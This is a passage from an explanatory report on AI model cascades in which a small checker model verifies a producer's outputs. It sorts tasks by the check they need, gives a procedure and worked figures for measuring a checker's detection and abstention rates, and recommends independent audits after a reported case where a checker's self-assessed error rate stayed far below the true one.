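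The executor decides when to consult the advisor, so it can fail to ask when it most needs help. In Anthropic's internal tests, reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult the advisor if it hadn't done so in its first turn raised its task completion rate by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's results. Reminding the executor too early can also hurt, because it then asks before it has read enough of the problem. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it tells developers to test the arrangement on their own work.

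Dividing the work may also be unnecessary. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) argues that many applications can cut costs without losing performance by reusing stored text, improving their instructions and adjusting the model's effort setting. One model on a lower setting is simpler to run than a cascade, and nobody has to measure a checker's errors.

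### Sorting tasks by the checker they need

The table sorts ten tasks by the least expensive check that seems likely to be reliable. This sorting is inferred from the evidence on checkers, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Task for the checker | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a data file follow the required format? | Small checker | A program can test every field, though it can't tell whether a well-formed account number is the right one. |
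| Does a quotation appear in its source? | Small checker | A text search settles it. Whether the passage supports the writer's point is a harder question. |
| Is a long list sorted correctly? | Small checker | Comparing neighbouring entries and confirming that none is missing takes no special knowledge. |
| Does a program work, given thorough tests? | Small checker | The checker only runs the tests and reads the result. Whoever wrote them did the difficult part. |
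| Is each step of a difficult written solution valid? | Stronger checker | Models that missed most wrong steps in Olympiad solutions still accepted nearly all the correct ones. |
| Does a plan leave out a case? | Stronger checker, at least for the checklist | The checker has to know what a complete plan contains. A small model can go through a list once it exists. |
| Is a claim in an established specialist field true? | Stronger checker, or a source | Larger models know more facts, but a small model with the right passage may do as well. |
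| Is a new proof correct? | Outside evidence | Models can accept polished errors and reject correct work they can't follow. A formal proof or a specialist's reading is better evidence. |
| Is a program free of security holes? | Outside evidence | A failed search for holes leaves other attacks untried. A formal proof can rule out particular kinds. |
| Will a new diet improve people's health? | Outside evidence | The answer depends on a trial that nobody has run. |

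An experiment reported by Elbakoury and colleagues supports using a direct test where one exists. Small models answered questions whose correct values were in a supplied source. Of the answers accepted because the model's stated confidence met a threshold of 90 out of 100, 81% were wrong. A program that compared the answers with the source accepted only about 27% of them, but none of those were wrong. Because the program accepted only about 68 answers, its true error rate could still be a few percent.

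A task can move between groups depending on what the checker has to work with. A small model can check a specialist claim if the user supplies a page that settles it, but a program without thorough tests needs a stronger model, as difficult written solutions do. For an unfamiliar task, demand ratings such as ADeLe's can suggest whether it needs specialist knowledge. The choice also depends on the kind of error, since a small model may catch a contradiction in a plan but miss an omission. Contracts need a better check than newsletters because errors in them can do more harm.

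### Testing a placement

A user can test whether a task belongs in the first group before relying on a small checker:

1. Collect tasks of the kind in question and have the intended producer do them.
2. Establish which results are correct by a method that doesn't involve the checker, such as running them or asking a specialist.
3. Give the checker a mix of correct and wrong results without the answers, and record each acceptance, rejection and abstention.
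4. Run the strong model on the tasks that the checker didn't accept, and measure its accuracy on those.
5. Put the rates, the producer's usual success rate and the costs into the calculation above.

The wrong results in the sample should be the producer's own, because planted errors are often easier to find, as with the altered citations described earlier. If the producer rarely fails, the user can have it do more tasks and put all of its failures in the sample. The formula should then use the producer's real success rate, not its rate in the sample.

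Abstentions need their own column. Suppose a checker sees 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

| Answers | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| 100 wrong | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The recognition rate is 0.8 and the detection rate 0.6. The checker accepted only 20% of the wrong answers because it abstained on another 20%. If the producer is right 80% of the time in practice, 94% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 90% if abstentions were counted as acceptances. The strong model would have to do the tasks the checker abstained on as well as those it rejected, which together make up 32% of all tasks.

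A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a checker's detection rate. If a checker catches 35 of 50 wrong answers, its detection rate is 0.7 in the sample, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.81. Across that range, the break-even point with the strong model in the worked example varies from about 90 units to about 230. With 200 wrong answers, the range for the detection rate narrows to between 0.63 and 0.76.

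An average can also hide a group of tasks on which the checker or the small model always fails. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but wrong on every question about one type of drug interaction. A user who knows that some tasks matter more than others should measure the rates on those tasks separately or send them straight to the strong model.

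The checker's own verdicts can't show whether it keeps working. When Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on a stronger model's corrections, the small model got worse, and the error rate of the cascade's output rose from 14% to as high as 32%. The checker's verdicts put the error rate near 3% throughout. This was a single training run, but the checker's estimate was already far too low before the retraining began.

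They recommend having someone regularly check a random sample of the output by an independent method. In the worked example, about 8 of every 100 accepted answers are wrong with the better checker and about 18 with the worse one, so auditing 100 accepted answers will usually reveal a drop in the detection rate as large as the difference between the two checkers.
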